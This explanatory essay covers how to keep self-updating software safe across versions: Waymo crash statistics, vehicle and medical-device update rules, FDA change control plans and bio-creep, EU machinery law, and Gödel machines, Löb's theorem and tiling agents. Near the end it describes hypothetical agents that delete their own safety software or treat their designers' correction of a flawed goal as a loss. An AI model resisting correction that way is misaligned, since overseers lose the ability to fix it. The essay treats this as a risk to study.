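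In Waymo's analysis, the reduction in serious-injury crashes rose from 92% at about 170 million miles to 94% at 220 million and 95% at 271 million. A pooled figure generally improves only if recent driving is better than the earlier average, so a sharp recent decline in safety is unlikely. With so few serious crashes, though, two or three more would change the trend. The pooled record is best read as evidence about how Waymo produces software. It supports a claim about the next version only if one believes the company will keep producing software as carefully as before.

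### If the cars changed without review

More frequent updates mean less evidence about each version's safety. If the whole fleet received new software every day, each version would drive about 560,000 miles. A day without a death would show only that the version's death rate was below about 490 times that of human drivers.

The problem would be far worse if each car learned on its own. Cars in a fleet can share evidence because they run the same software, so a mile driven in Austin is also evidence about a car in Phoenix. If every car changed itself, each would run its own version and need its own evidence. A taxi that drove 200 miles between changes without a failure would show only that it fails less than once in about 67 miles.

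Without a review, nobody has grounds to believe that the latest version is no worse than the one before, so the miles driven by earlier versions cannot count as evidence for it either. The safety case then has to rest on a guarantee about the update rule itself, or about limits that no version can exceed. A driverless car can use such limits to some extent, since it can usually brake to a stop. But stopping in a fast lane or on a level crossing is also dangerous, and a monitor that decides when to brake needs to recognise pedestrians and vehicles, which is a large part of what the learned software is for.

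### What vehicle rules say about updates

In most countries outside North America, an authority has to approve a type of vehicle before manufacturers may sell it, often under United Nations regulations. UN Regulation No. 156, which covers software, requires manufacturers to have an audited system for managing updates and to work out whether an update affects anything the authority approved. If it does, the manufacturer needs approval for the change before installing it. GlobalAutoRegs' *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) records a 2022 meeting of the UN working group on automated vehicles, where the car industry's representative agreed that this applies to new versions of AI software. GlobalAutoRegs is a website that catalogues documents on vehicle rules.

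The UN's vehicle forum adopted guidance on AI in June 2024. According to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024), an update must not "significantly modify certified functions" unless certification resumes. The word "significantly" leaves room for judgement, especially when a neural network has been retrained, because its weights do not show which behaviour has changed.

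These rules have no agreed provision for systems that learn in use. According to a paper on AI in vehicle safety systems, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, regulated systems do not train in the field, and retraining creates a new version that the manufacturer must validate again and release under Regulation No. 156. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that by 2021 the working group had listed continuous learning in an individual vehicle as an unresolved issue.

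In June 2026 the forum approved what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. One of them, draft UN Regulation No. 185, covers approval. A United Nations notice (2026) starts a six-month period for objections, which ends in late January 2027. Meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explain that the draft relies less on pass/fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring after release. Approval therefore depends partly on the organisation that will write later versions of the software. This suits software that changes often, but an audit of an organisation cannot establish a failure rate for its software.

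A parallel global technical regulation is meant for countries that do not use UN approvals, including the United States, which contains all the areas in Waymo's record. *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), from the American road safety regulator NHTSA, says each participating country decides whether to adopt the regulation in its own law. NHTSA does not approve vehicles or their software in advance. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA can demand a recall if a defect appears.

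Some governments want to rely even more on the manufacturer's organisation. In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed auditing how manufacturers manage data, testing and changes to their AI. According to GlobalAutoRegs, this would avoid the need to re-approve model updates. Japan asked the regulators to look at end-to-end systems, in which a single model does the whole driving task from camera image to decision. With such a model it is difficult to reproduce a decision, find the cause of a crash, or argue that an update changed only how the car responds to towed trucks.

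## Medical software and industrial machines whose changes are approved in advance

Regulatory review of every important update can become the slowest step in improving a product. The United States lets medical device manufacturers avoid this delay through an approach that neither of the aviation authorities has adopted. When a manufacturer first applies for approval, it can describe the changes it expects to make later and how it will test them. If it follows that plan, it can release the updates without applying again. The regulator has then approved a procedure for producing new versions, so the safety claim depends partly on the update rule.

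### Locked and adaptive algorithms

In a 2019 discussion paper, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) distinguished locked algorithms from adaptive ones. A locked algorithm always gives the same result for the same input and does not change with use. An adaptive algorithm keeps learning, so the same scan could produce different answers in March and June. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) noted in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* that the agency had until then approved only locked algorithms.

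The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. A later change generally requires another submission. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* raises the concern that an algorithm that keeps learning could come to differ from the version the agency reviewed.

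A locked algorithm can still evolve offline. The 2019 paper proposed making these offline updates easier through what the FDA now calls a predetermined change control plan.

### What a plan contains

According to Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024), a law firm's summary, the agency issued its final guidance in December 2024. The current version, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan have three parts. ContaCT, software that alerts a specialist when a brain scan seems to show a blocked artery, can illustrate them. It detected 87% of blockages in the evaluation before its approval. Suppose its manufacturer wanted to add scans from a new brand of scanner:

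- The description of modifications would name the change, in this case retraining on scans from that brand.
- The modification protocol would set out how the manufacturer collects the scans, retrains the algorithm, tests it and installs it. It might require the new version to detect at least 87% of blockages on both the old scanners and the new one.
- The impact assessment would weigh the benefits and risks, such as the risk that training on new scans makes the software worse on old ones.

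*Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation* stresses that the protocol's acceptance criteria must be set in advance. Otherwise, a manufacturer could look at the results and then choose a test that the candidate happened to pass.

A plan covers only the changes it describes. Turning the stroke software into a tumour detector would give it a new intended use, which normally requires a new submission. The American, Canadian and British regulators agreed in 2023 that planned changes should be clearly defined and verifiable, according to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*. A plan that only promises to improve the algorithm as data arrive would be too vague to meet these criteria.

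### An update to Fibresolve

Fibresolve is software that helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The FDA authorised a change control plan along with the original device, and *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update made under that plan. The algorithm stayed locked while in use, and the developers retrained it offline. The plan set conditions the new version had to meet before it could replace the old one.

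First, it had to meet the same targets for overall sensitivity and specificity as the original device. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the software correctly identifies, and specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it correctly clears.

No patient's data could appear in both the training set and the test set. Otherwise the network might recognise a patient's lungs from an earlier scan and score better than it would on a new patient.

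The developers also had to compare the new version's results for subgroups of patients with the previous version's. The new version had to be non-inferior, meaning not worse by more than a set margin.

The update gate is therefore a set of written criteria that the FDA accepted in advance and the manufacturer applies. The FDA does not review each candidate before release, which saves time but makes the choice of criteria more important, because any weakness in them will affect every later update.

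### How many devices have plans

Patryk Dabek and colleagues at Washington University in St. Louis found that only 43 (5.4%) of 794 AI-enabled devices authorised by the FDA from 2023 to 2025 had a predetermined change control plan (Eglovitch, 2026, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*).

*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a much higher share for 2024 alone, with plans for 28 of 168 devices, or 16.7%. The figures are hard to reconcile, because if both were right, the other 626 devices in the longer study would have only 15 plans between them. The researchers probably counted devices or plans differently. In both studies, at least five devices in six have no plan.

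There seems to be no publicly documented case of an authorised device that learns continuously in use. The rules may allow one, since *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation* presents plans as useful for algorithms that learn continuously. But public information is too incomplete to show whether one exists. In Dabek's study, 10% of the plans had no reported list of modifications and 17% had no reported protocol for making them.

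### How acceptable updates add up to a bad device

Suppose a device detects 90% of cases, and the rules allow each update to detect up to 1 percentage point fewer than the previous version. The first update could detect 89%, the second 88%, and the tenth 80%. Every update would have passed, although a regulator would presumably have rejected a single update that cut detection from 90% to 80%. Feng and colleagues call this gradual decline bio-creep, a term from drug trials, where it can happen when each new drug only has to be not much worse than the last.

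A regulator can't solve the problem just by demanding proof that nothing has got worse, because test results vary by chance. Suppose two versions both detect 90% of cases, and a developer tests each on a separate group of patients. To have an 80% chance of showing that the new version loses no more than a margin m, with a 5% risk of approving one that loses exactly that much, the developer needs about

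n = 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 × (1.645 + 0.84)² / m²

patients with the disease in each group. A margin of 5 percentage points requires about 450, and a margin of 1 point about 11,000. Testing both versions on the same patients usually requires fewer, but a narrow margin is always expensive.

Feng and colleagues study a stricter rule than the one in the first example. It requires a candidate to stay within the margin on every measure and be better on at least one. Bio-creep can still happen if updates improve one measure while worsening another.

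For example, a device might start with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and a margin of 5 points. The first update lowers sensitivity to 87.5% but raises specificity to 91.25%. The second raises sensitivity to 88.75% but lowers specificity to 88.75%. Both updates satisfy the rule, yet the device is now worse than the original on both measures. After eight such updates, both measures are at 85%.

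A manufacturer can cause this without intending to, by trying to make the device cheaper or simpler or by repeatedly fitting its models too closely to the training data. Feng and colleagues also point out that makers of medical products have sometimes changed them for commercial reasons, such as making it harder for competitors to compare their own products with the changed ones.

### Six ways to approve an update

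Feng and colleagues compared six approval policies in simulation. They count an approval as bad if the new version is unacceptable compared with at least one previously approved version, even if it is acceptable compared with the latest one approved.

| Policy | Approves a candidate that | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | Exists at all | Nothing |
| Reset | Is acceptable compared with the latest approved version | The error rate of each test, at 5% |
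| Baseline | Is acceptable compared with the original | The error rate of each test, at 5% |
| BAC | Is acceptable compared with every approved version | The expected number of bad approvals in a recent period |
| BABR | Is acceptable compared with every approved version | Bad approvals in relation to the number of proven improvements |
| Fixed | Never | All changes, by refusing them |

BAC, short for "bad approval count", sets a budget for the expected number of bad approvals, which in the simulations was 0.2 in any window of 15 time steps. Each candidate uses part of the budget until its tests are old enough to leave the window. If the developer proposes one candidate per step and spreads the budget evenly, each gets an error rate of a little over 1%, compared with 5% under Reset. Detecting the same improvement then takes about 50% more data than under Reset.

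BABR, for "bad approval and benchmark ratios", starts with a similar budget but adds to it whenever a version proves better than the last benchmark. A manufacturer whose past updates were real improvements can therefore get further updates approved more easily.

The table shows the approved version's average sensitivity over each simulation, in percent. In the first simulation, candidates slowly got worse in the way described above. In the second, they improved for a time and then alternately worsened and improved. In the third, the developer retrained the same model on a growing dataset, and in the fourth, every candidate was a large improvement.

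| Policy | Slow decline | Ups and downs | Growing dataset | Large improvements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | not reported | 76.2 | 92.2 | 79.0 |
| Reset | 76.1 | 79.1 | 84.0 | 77.1 |
| Baseline | 78.1 | 76.6 | 84.5 | 77.9 |
| BAC | 78.4 | 78.7 | 82.5 | 75.3 |
| BABR | 78.4 | 78.7 | 82.5 | 75.7 |
| Fixed | 78.8 | 69.7 | 57.4 | 68.2 |

In the slow decline, Reset approved about nine updates on average, and both sensitivity and specificity fell from about 79% to 72%. BAC and BABR approved about one, and both measures fell by a percentage point or less. Baseline did well here but badly in the second simulation. Once a device has improved, Baseline lets it fall back to about the original's level.

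The drawback of caution is clearest with the growing dataset. BAC approved about two updates and Blind approved 38. Both finished with a sensitivity of 95% or more, but patients spent longer with older versions under BAC, so its average sensitivity was almost 10 points lower. Refusing all updates was far worse. A locked device that never changes avoids bio-creep, but its patients miss out on any better versions that become available.

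These results come from 50 runs of each simulation. The researchers designed the candidate updates, so the results don't show how often real manufacturers propose bad ones.

They also assume a constant population of patients, which is a serious limitation because a changing population is one of the main reasons to update a device. In another simulation, the ranking of the versions changed over time, so a candidate could look better during the test but be worse afterwards. Average sensitivity was 68.7% under BAC and 71.2% with no updates. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) looks for policies that limit errors when the data shift.

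Even if the population stays constant, BAC and BABR can't control errors indefinitely without giving up many good updates. Feng and colleagues suggest a compromise in which experts do a full review every couple of years and an automatic policy handles the updates in between.

The Fibresolve plan seems to protect overall results better than subgroup results. Overall sensitivity and specificity have fixed targets, so repeated updates can't steadily lower them without failing the test. The plan compares subgroup results with those of the prior version, as in Reset. If later updates use the same comparison and there is no fixed minimum, results for a small group of patients could decline a little with each update.

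### Why manufacturers and hospitals may prefer locked software

Dabek and colleagues call the low use of plans a possible missed opportunity. They found that manufacturers with different levels of experience could generally get plans authorised, and concluded that the barriers to using them remain "unidentified". The explanations that follow are plausible, but nobody has established how much each one matters.

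One difficulty is that it can take years to learn whether a device was right. Feng and colleagues describe a study of a blood test for cancer that the company GRAIL was developing. Researchers in the study judge the test by whether a doctor diagnoses cancer within 30 months, so a developer that released monthly updates would have produced 30 versions before getting complete results for the first.

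Doctors may also use different standards to diagnose the disease, and some patients never get a definite answer. A positive test result can change the outcome, since it may lead to closer examination or earlier treatment. If the disease is rare, a study must also follow many people to find enough cases. When 1% of those tested have the disease, finding 450 cases means following about 45,000 people.

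Updates also create work for hospitals. Staff learn from experience when to trust a device, and a new version can make that experience misleading, so they need to know when the device has changed. Eglovitch reports that only 74% of the plans in Dabek's study specified how the manufacturer would notify users. Of those, 70% relied at least partly on new labels or instructions, and 30% included direct correspondence. A careful hospital would also want to check how each new version performs on its own patients.

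Liability probably matters as well. If software misses a tumour, lawyers may need to establish which version read the scan and whether it had passed its tests. This is much harder if each hospital's copy learns separately than if the software changes rarely.

A manufacturer that writes a plan has to commit to particular changes and criteria before it knows what the next few years of data will show. A company that expects to make only one or two major updates may find it simpler to seek approval for each one at the time.

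### Machines with "self-evolving behaviour"

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), covers products such as industrial robots, presses and saws, but largely leaves aircraft and cars to other laws. It has special rules for "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" but does not define the term.

Manufacturers can assess many machines themselves, but according to a summary by the European Parliament, a third party must assess products in six higher-risk categories. Two of these categories concern machine learning. One covers separately sold safety components with self-evolving behaviour, and the other covers similar systems built into a machine.

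Both categories apply only if the learned system performs a safety function. A camera system that stops a saw when it recognises a hand would qualify if its behaviour is self-evolving. A robot arm that learns to grip boxes more firmly might not qualify if a conventional light barrier stops it when someone comes near. If the system is built into a machine, the third party assesses only that system, not the whole machine.

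The regulation also limits what a machine may change or do:

- The manufacturer has to set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning.
- A self-evolving control system must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space.
- People must be able to correct the machine at all times in order to keep it safe.

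The manufacturer's risk assessment must also cover foreseeable hazards from the behaviour the machine is intended to develop. Software-based safety systems in self-evolving machines must record data on their safety decisions, and these records must remain available for a year. Records of safety software versions uploaded after sale must remain available for five years.

In a fenced cell, a robot arm could therefore learn a faster way to stack boxes, but it could not learn to reach over the fence or ignore the sensor on the gate. Movement is fairly easy to limit, because a separate controller can check the arm's position whatever the robot has learned. It is harder to tell in advance whether a change in a learned person-detector "could lead to hazardous situations", because the manufacturer finds it hard to predict how the detector will behave after the change.

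### Does a frozen system count?

Most learned systems in machines stop changing before installation, so it matters a great deal whether "self-evolving" includes them. Intertek (2025), a company that tests and certifies products, argues that it does. On this reading, a neural network evolved during training, and its later behaviour still reflects that process. Frozen networks can also respond unpredictably to new situations, so the risks that justify an outside assessment remain after training ends. Intertek sells assessment services and would benefit from the broader reading, though this doesn't make its argument wrong.

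The narrower reading includes only systems that keep changing. The IoT M2M Council's *EU Agrees Embedded Tech Regulatory Changes*, a trade group article, gives the example of an industrial algorithm that continuously updates.

The regulation's wording seems to fit the narrower reading better. It refers to a machine's "learning phase" and to hazards that may arise over its lifecycle from an "intended evolution" of its behaviour, which would be an odd way to describe a network with frozen weights. But the narrower reading would leave the category almost empty, and manufacturers could assess many frozen networks themselves even when people's safety depends on them.

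A manufacturer that wrongly chooses the narrower reading will have sold machines without the assessment the law requires. Some manufacturers may therefore pay for an outside assessment even if they doubt they need one.

Most of the regulation applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces the Machinery Directive of 2006.

### Planned changes and feedback loops under the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, also allows changes to be approved in advance. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that a substantial modification to a high-risk system requires a new conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the law's requirements. Changes are exempt if the provider defined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

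This resembles the American plan but gives less guidance. The Act does not specify how precisely the provider must describe its future changes. Its definition of a substantial modification also does not match any single concept in EU medical device law. A manufacturer might therefore satisfy one set of rules and still be unsure whether an update needs a new assessment under the other.

As adopted in 2024, the Act also covers high-risk systems that continue to learn in use. Their providers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence the data the system later receives. Suppose a hospital has two groups of 1,000 patients, and 100 people in each group have a certain disease. Software selects patients for scans, and only a scan can reveal the disease. If the software selects 60 of the ill patients in the first group and 20 in the second, the hospital's records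 will suggest disease rates of 6% and 2%, although the true rate is 10% in both. If the software learns from these records, it may select even fewer people from the second group, making the records more misleading.

Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* of July 2026, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, the AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the European Commission must add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

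The new machinery requirements must reflect the part of the AI Act that contains the rule on feedback loops. The omnibus does not list the exception for planned changes among the provisions to carry over. But the Machinery Regulation already has a similar exception, because it counts a change as a substantial modification only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.

*Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an article by EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows workplace safety in Europe, says that manufacturers should in principle not have to carry out two separate assessments, but that the practical effect will depend on what the Commission writes. Until then, the dispute over frozen systems also remains open.

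The omnibus also delays the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. These rules apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products that the Act still covers directly, including medical devices, and from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, such as certain biometric systems.

High-risk systems already on the market before the relevant date generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. If a system is intended for use by a public authority, the provider must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The general rule spares manufacturers from reworking older products, but it also gives them a reason to avoid major updates that might improve those products, because such updates could make the new requirements apply.

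## The Gödel machine, which must prove each change before making it

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. A proof covers every case that its assumptions allow, whereas the tests in a medical device's change control plan cover only a sample of patients, so a device can pass them all and still be worse than the version it replaces. The safety claim for a Gödel machine would apply to its update rule, and so to versions that nobody has examined. The design has remained largely theoretical, and nobody seems to have built a Gödel machine that improved itself substantially.

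### How the machine works

The machine starts with two programs that share its computing time. A problem solver, such as an ordinary learning algorithm, does the machine's work from the first step, perhaps badly. A proof searcher looks for improvements to all the software, including itself. It relies on axioms, statements that it may use without proof, which describe:

- the hardware, such as how each instruction changes the memory;
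- the software, meaning the exact contents of the memory at the start;
- the environment, including which inputs may follow from the machine's outputs, and how probable they are;
- the goal, in the form of a utility function, typically the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life, after computing costs;
- ordinary arithmetic, logic and probability theory.

The search then proceeds as follows:

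1. The searcher runs a short program, called a proof technique, for a limited time. The technique can write a candidate into a reserved part of the memory and build a proof about it.
2. The proof grows one line at a time. A new line can be an axiom, a conclusion that follows from earlier lines, or a record of what the memory currently contains. No instruction can add an invalid line.
3. The technique can ask whether the latest line is a target theorem, a statement of the form

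   expected utility of switching to the candidate at time t > expected utility of not switching at time t.

4. If it is, and time t has not yet passed, the candidate takes over at t. It may overwrite all the software, including the proof searcher.

If the machine doesn't switch, it keeps searching and may find something better. Suppose it would earn 120 points over the rest of its life with candidate A alone, but 130 if it waited for candidate B, after allowing for the delay. If A would end the search, the target theorem for A is false. If A leaves the search running, the machine could adopt A now and B later and earn, say, 140, so the theorem is true.

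### What the optimality theorem covers

Schmidhuber proves that every switch is "globally optimal" if the axioms are consistent (contain no contradiction). This means that switching gives the machine higher expected utility than waiting for any alternative its searcher might find later. The result follows almost immediately from the target theorem, because the option of not switching already includes finding those alternatives later.

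Expected utility also covers everything the new version will do later, including its own rewrites. A candidate that would ruin itself in its third rewrite therefore has low expected utility from the start. In this way, the design tries to keep risk from building up over a long series of updates.

The theorem guarantees less than the word "optimal" suggests. It holds even for a machine that never finds a proof and so never changes. It does not cover harms that the utility function leaves out. It also assumes only that the axioms are consistent, which is too weak for a claim about real machines, because consistent axioms can still be false.

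### A correct proof from wrong axioms

Suppose a warehouse robot's axioms state that nobody enters aisle 4 at night. The robot might prove that it would make more deliveries if it deleted its pedestrian detector and drove faster there. If the company then hires night cleaners, the robot may hit one of them, although its proof contains no error. It has also deleted the software that could have revealed that the axiom was now false. Schmidhuber acknowledges that a Gödel machine may delete most of its own software, including the proof searcher, if repeating one simple action earns the most reward.

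If the robot keeps the detector and sees a cleaner, it can derive both that the aisle is empty and that it is not, because it may use its observations as lines in a proof. In ordinary logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so the robot can then derive a target theorem for any candidate.

Schmidhuber replies that axioms can express uncertainty. If the axioms give a 0.1% chance that someone enters the aisle on a given night, a cleaner's arrival is unlikely but doesn't contradict them. The axioms can also allow for a very large set of environments, or for errors in the hardware. Such axioms are less likely to be false, though the 0.1% could still be wrong. They also make proofs harder to find, because fewer rewrites are provably useful when the axioms specify less about the machine's surroundings.

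### The cost of finding a proof

The initial searcher gives shorter proof techniques more time. If the programming language has K instructions, a technique with l instructions has a weight of 1/Kˡ. In phase i, each technique with a weight of at least 1/2ⁱ runs for up to 2ⁱ × weight steps. A technique with a weight of 1/8 therefore gets one step in phase 3, two in phase 4 and four in phase 5.

Schmidhuber proves that this search takes at most a constant multiple of the time the fastest suitable technique would need on its own. But the constant is roughly 1/weight, which can be enormous. With 16 instructions to choose from, a technique of 20 instructions has a weight of about 1 in 10²⁴. Even if that technique needed only 1,000 steps to finish its proof, the search might take around 38 billion years to run those steps on a computer that performs a billion steps per second.

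Schmidhuber answers that the machine can improve its searcher too, and that designers can supply useful theorems at the start. Some proofs may also be short. To justify making a subroutine twice as fast, for example, the machine may only need to show that the benefit exceeds the small loss from making the change, without calculating any utility exactly. These points are correct, but the first improvement still has to come from the slow searcher or from the designers.

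In *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, Young reports ongoing work showing that even simplified forms of self-verification are NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. This result concerns the hardest cases, so useful rewrites might still be easy to verify. Some researchers judge rewrites on benchmark tests to avoid the computation that proofs require, as Wang, Piękos and colleagues do in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*.

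### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

Even with unlimited computing time, a machine that relies on proof has difficulty trusting a successor that reasons as strongly as it does. The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It applies to any formal theory T that can express arithmetic and has axioms a computer can list. One example is ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. For any statement φ:

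if T proves "if T proves φ, then φ is true", then T proves φ.

This follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves "if T proves φ, then φ is true". Adding the axiom "φ is false" to T gives a larger theory that can prove that T does not prove φ. The larger theory can then prove its own consistency, since adding "φ is false" creates a contradiction only if T proves φ. By Gödel's theorem, the larger theory is therefore inconsistent, so T proves φ.

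So a consistent theory T cannot prove that everything it proves is true. If it could, it would prove "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", and by Löb's theorem it would then prove 0 = 1.

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) applies this to agents that build successors similar to themselves, with similar goals. It calls such agents "tiling" because the successors form a repeating pattern. An agent of this kind faces the Löbian obstacle as soon as it tries to approve its first successor.

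Suppose version 1 of a program controls the pressure valve of a chemical tank. It sets the valve only in ways that it has proved safe in T. It is considering replacing itself with version 2, which is faster but follows the same rule. To approve the replacement, version 1 could try to reason as follows:

1. If version 2 chooses a setting, then T proves that the setting is safe. Version 1 can establish this by examining version 2's code.
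2. If T proves that a setting is safe, then it is safe.
3. Therefore, every setting that version 2 chooses is safe.

An engineer who believes T's axioms would accept the second step. But by Löb's theorem, version 1 can prove that step only for settings it can already prove safe, so it would have to check version 2's decisions one by one, in advance. If the right setting depends on 20 sensors with 100 possible readings each, there are 10⁴⁰ situations to check. Version 1 would have the same difficulty approving an exact copy of itself, so version 2's speed is not the problem.

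*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes an agent with a safe default action, such as doing nothing, and an untrusted component that suggests alternatives. The agent accepts a suggestion only if it comes with a valid proof that it is at least as good as the default. The agent can justify a successor of the same design if the successor's default is at least as good as its own and the agent can trust the successor's proofs. Löb's theorem prevents this trust when both use the same theory.

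Fallenstein and Soares also argue that a Gödel machine can't rule out that continuing unchanged would be just as good as switching to any candidate program. The machine can't prove that its own axioms are consistent. If they were inconsistent, the unchanged machine could prove anything, and might by luck switch to the best possible program. This seems too strong as a claim about every candidate. Schmidhuber gives an example in which pressing a lever earns the maximum reward, while the initial software is still busy with a long set-up phase. The machine can prove that pressing the lever now is better than waiting, because nothing it might prove later could beat the maximum. This proof relies on a known maximum, which most useful rewrites don't have.

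### Ways round the obstacle

The simplest idea is to add an axiom that lets the agent trust its own theory. By Löb's theorem, however, the enlarged theory is inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares illustrate what can go wrong with the procrastination paradox. An agent wants someone to press a button but does not care when. It reasons that if it waits, its identical successor will either press the button or have a proof that the button will get pressed later, so it decides that waiting is fine. Every successor reasons the same way, so the button never gets pressed.

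An agent can avoid the paradox by trusting only theories weaker than its own. Let T₀ be ZFC, let T₁ be ZFC plus the axiom that whatever T₀ proves is true, and so on. An agent using T₇ can approve a successor using T₆, which can approve one using T₅. After seven rewrites the agent reaches T₀ and can't justify another this way. Starting with T₁₀₀₀ would allow 1,000 rewrites, but each successor would still be able to prove less than the one before.

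Fallenstein found a more promising method that allows unlimited rewrites. It uses an infinite series of theories, each of which proves that the next can be trusted. But these proofs cover only statements that some checkable condition holds at every step, such as "up to time t, the AI has not destroyed the world". They don't cover "someone will eventually press the button", because no finite amount of waiting could show that it is false. This restriction would be acceptable for many safety properties. Fallenstein and Soares extend the method to agents that maximise a sum of rewards, provided that later rewards count for less and all the quantities are computable.

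*Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) shows that proof-based agents can also approve similar successors in environments with a specific causal structure. The result is limited to those environments, so relying on it requires establishing that the real environment has that structure.

One possible remedy is to use probabilities instead of certainties, since people trust their own future decisions without proving anything about them. Paul Christiano and others developed such a system, but according to Fallenstein and Soares, it is subject to the procrastination paradox in almost the same form.

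Another option is to keep part of the system fixed. A comment on *Seeking Collaborators*, a later call for research on tiling agents, suggests a learning algorithm whose upper level stays fixed while the AI beneath it can still become very powerful. If the fixed part includes the proof checker, people can judge the checker once, and no version has to prove that its successor's checker is sound. The system then can't improve the checker, but that seems a minor limitation for most applications.

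*Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) gives a related result, that no AI system can be safe, trusted and an artificial general intelligence at once. The paper defines a safe system as one that never makes a false claim, trust as the assumption that the system is safe, and artificial general intelligence as always matching or exceeding human ability. The argument, in the style of Alan Turing, uses a program P that asks the system whether P will ever stop. P stops if the answer is "never", and otherwise runs forever. Either answer would be false, so a safe system gives none, and P runs forever. A person who assumes that the system is safe can work this out, but the system can't say so without making it false. The definitions are very strict, and the result does not rule out a system that is better than people at nearly everything else.

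### Rice's theorem and programs nobody can classify

Rice's theorem, proved by the mathematician Henry Rice in 1953, concerns properties of what a program computes rather than how it is written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it has the property. People sometimes cite the theorem as evidence that software can't be verified at all.

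No algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it ever deletes a user's files. Given any harmless program Q, we can write a new program that runs Q and then deletes the files. The new program deletes them only if Q finishes, so an algorithm that could determine whether the files are deleted could also determine whether Q finishes. Turing proved that no algorithm can do this for every program.

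An update gate can accept only candidates that come with a valid proof, so it doesn't have to classify every program. Suppose a candidate deletes the files only if it finds an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes. Mathematicians believe that no such number exists but have not proved it, so the gate rejects a program that is probably harmless. The system then misses an improvement, but the developers can often avoid this by writing the program more simply.

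Schmidhuber's answer is similar. A Gödel machine ignores any change that it can't prove is an improvement, and Rice's theorem concerns infinite classes of functions, whereas a real machine deals with a limited number of events in its lifetime. The rejected changes may include the most valuable ones, but this limits the machine's performance and doesn't make it less safe, unless the current version is becoming dangerous because the world has changed.

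### Whether a machine would keep its goal

A proof that a successor will pursue its goal competently is of little use if that goal differs from the original agent's. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt et al., 2016) models two ways this could happen. In the first, each action both does something in the world and selects the policy the agent will follow at the next step. An agent that doesn't modify itself chooses its current policy again. In the second, the action selects the agent's next utility function, which indirectly changes its policy. The consequences are mostly similar, but some pitfalls occur only when the agent can change its utility function.

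Whether an agent has a reason to keep its goal depends on how it evaluates the future. Suppose a cleaning robot gets one point for each room it cleans and expects to clean 10 rooms. It could instead adopt a goal that awards 100 points for doing nothing.

| How the robot evaluates the future | Keep the goal | Change the goal |
|---|---|---|
| By its current goal, expecting its behaviour to change with the goal | 10 | 0 |
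| By whichever goal it will have at the time | 10 | 100 |
| By its current goal, assuming that it will go on cleaning anyway | 10 | 10 |

Only the first robot has a clear reason to keep its goal. The second would change it, and the third might do so for a trivial benefit, such as saving some memory.

*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) proves for one class of agents that an agent which evaluates modifications by its current utility function will not choose to change that function. The Gödel machine evaluates modifications the same way, but Schmidhuber allows one exception, where changing the utility function is provably better according to the old one. For example, a customer might give the robot access to 20 more rooms if it adopts slightly different priorities.

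An agent with the wrong goal has as much reason to keep it as an agent with the right one. If designers reward a robot for cleaning rooms but forget to penalise broken furniture, a robot that evaluates the future by its current goal would count their correction as a loss, because it would then clean fewer rooms. Goal preservation therefore supports a safety guarantee only if the original goal was right, or if people can change it without the agent's approval.

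### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes using proof more widely, including for AI systems that do not rewrite themselves. Its family of approaches has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier provides a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. It argues that above some level of risk or capability, developers should have to demonstrate such guarantees, under standards at least as strict as those for critical infrastructure.

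This is easier in some ways than what the Gödel machine attempts. The proof only has to show that the system is acceptable, not that it beats every alternative a search might find. If the verifier is fixed and separate from the system, the system also doesn't have to prove that its own reasoning is sound. But the world model has to be accurate, as do the Gödel machine's axioms about its environment.

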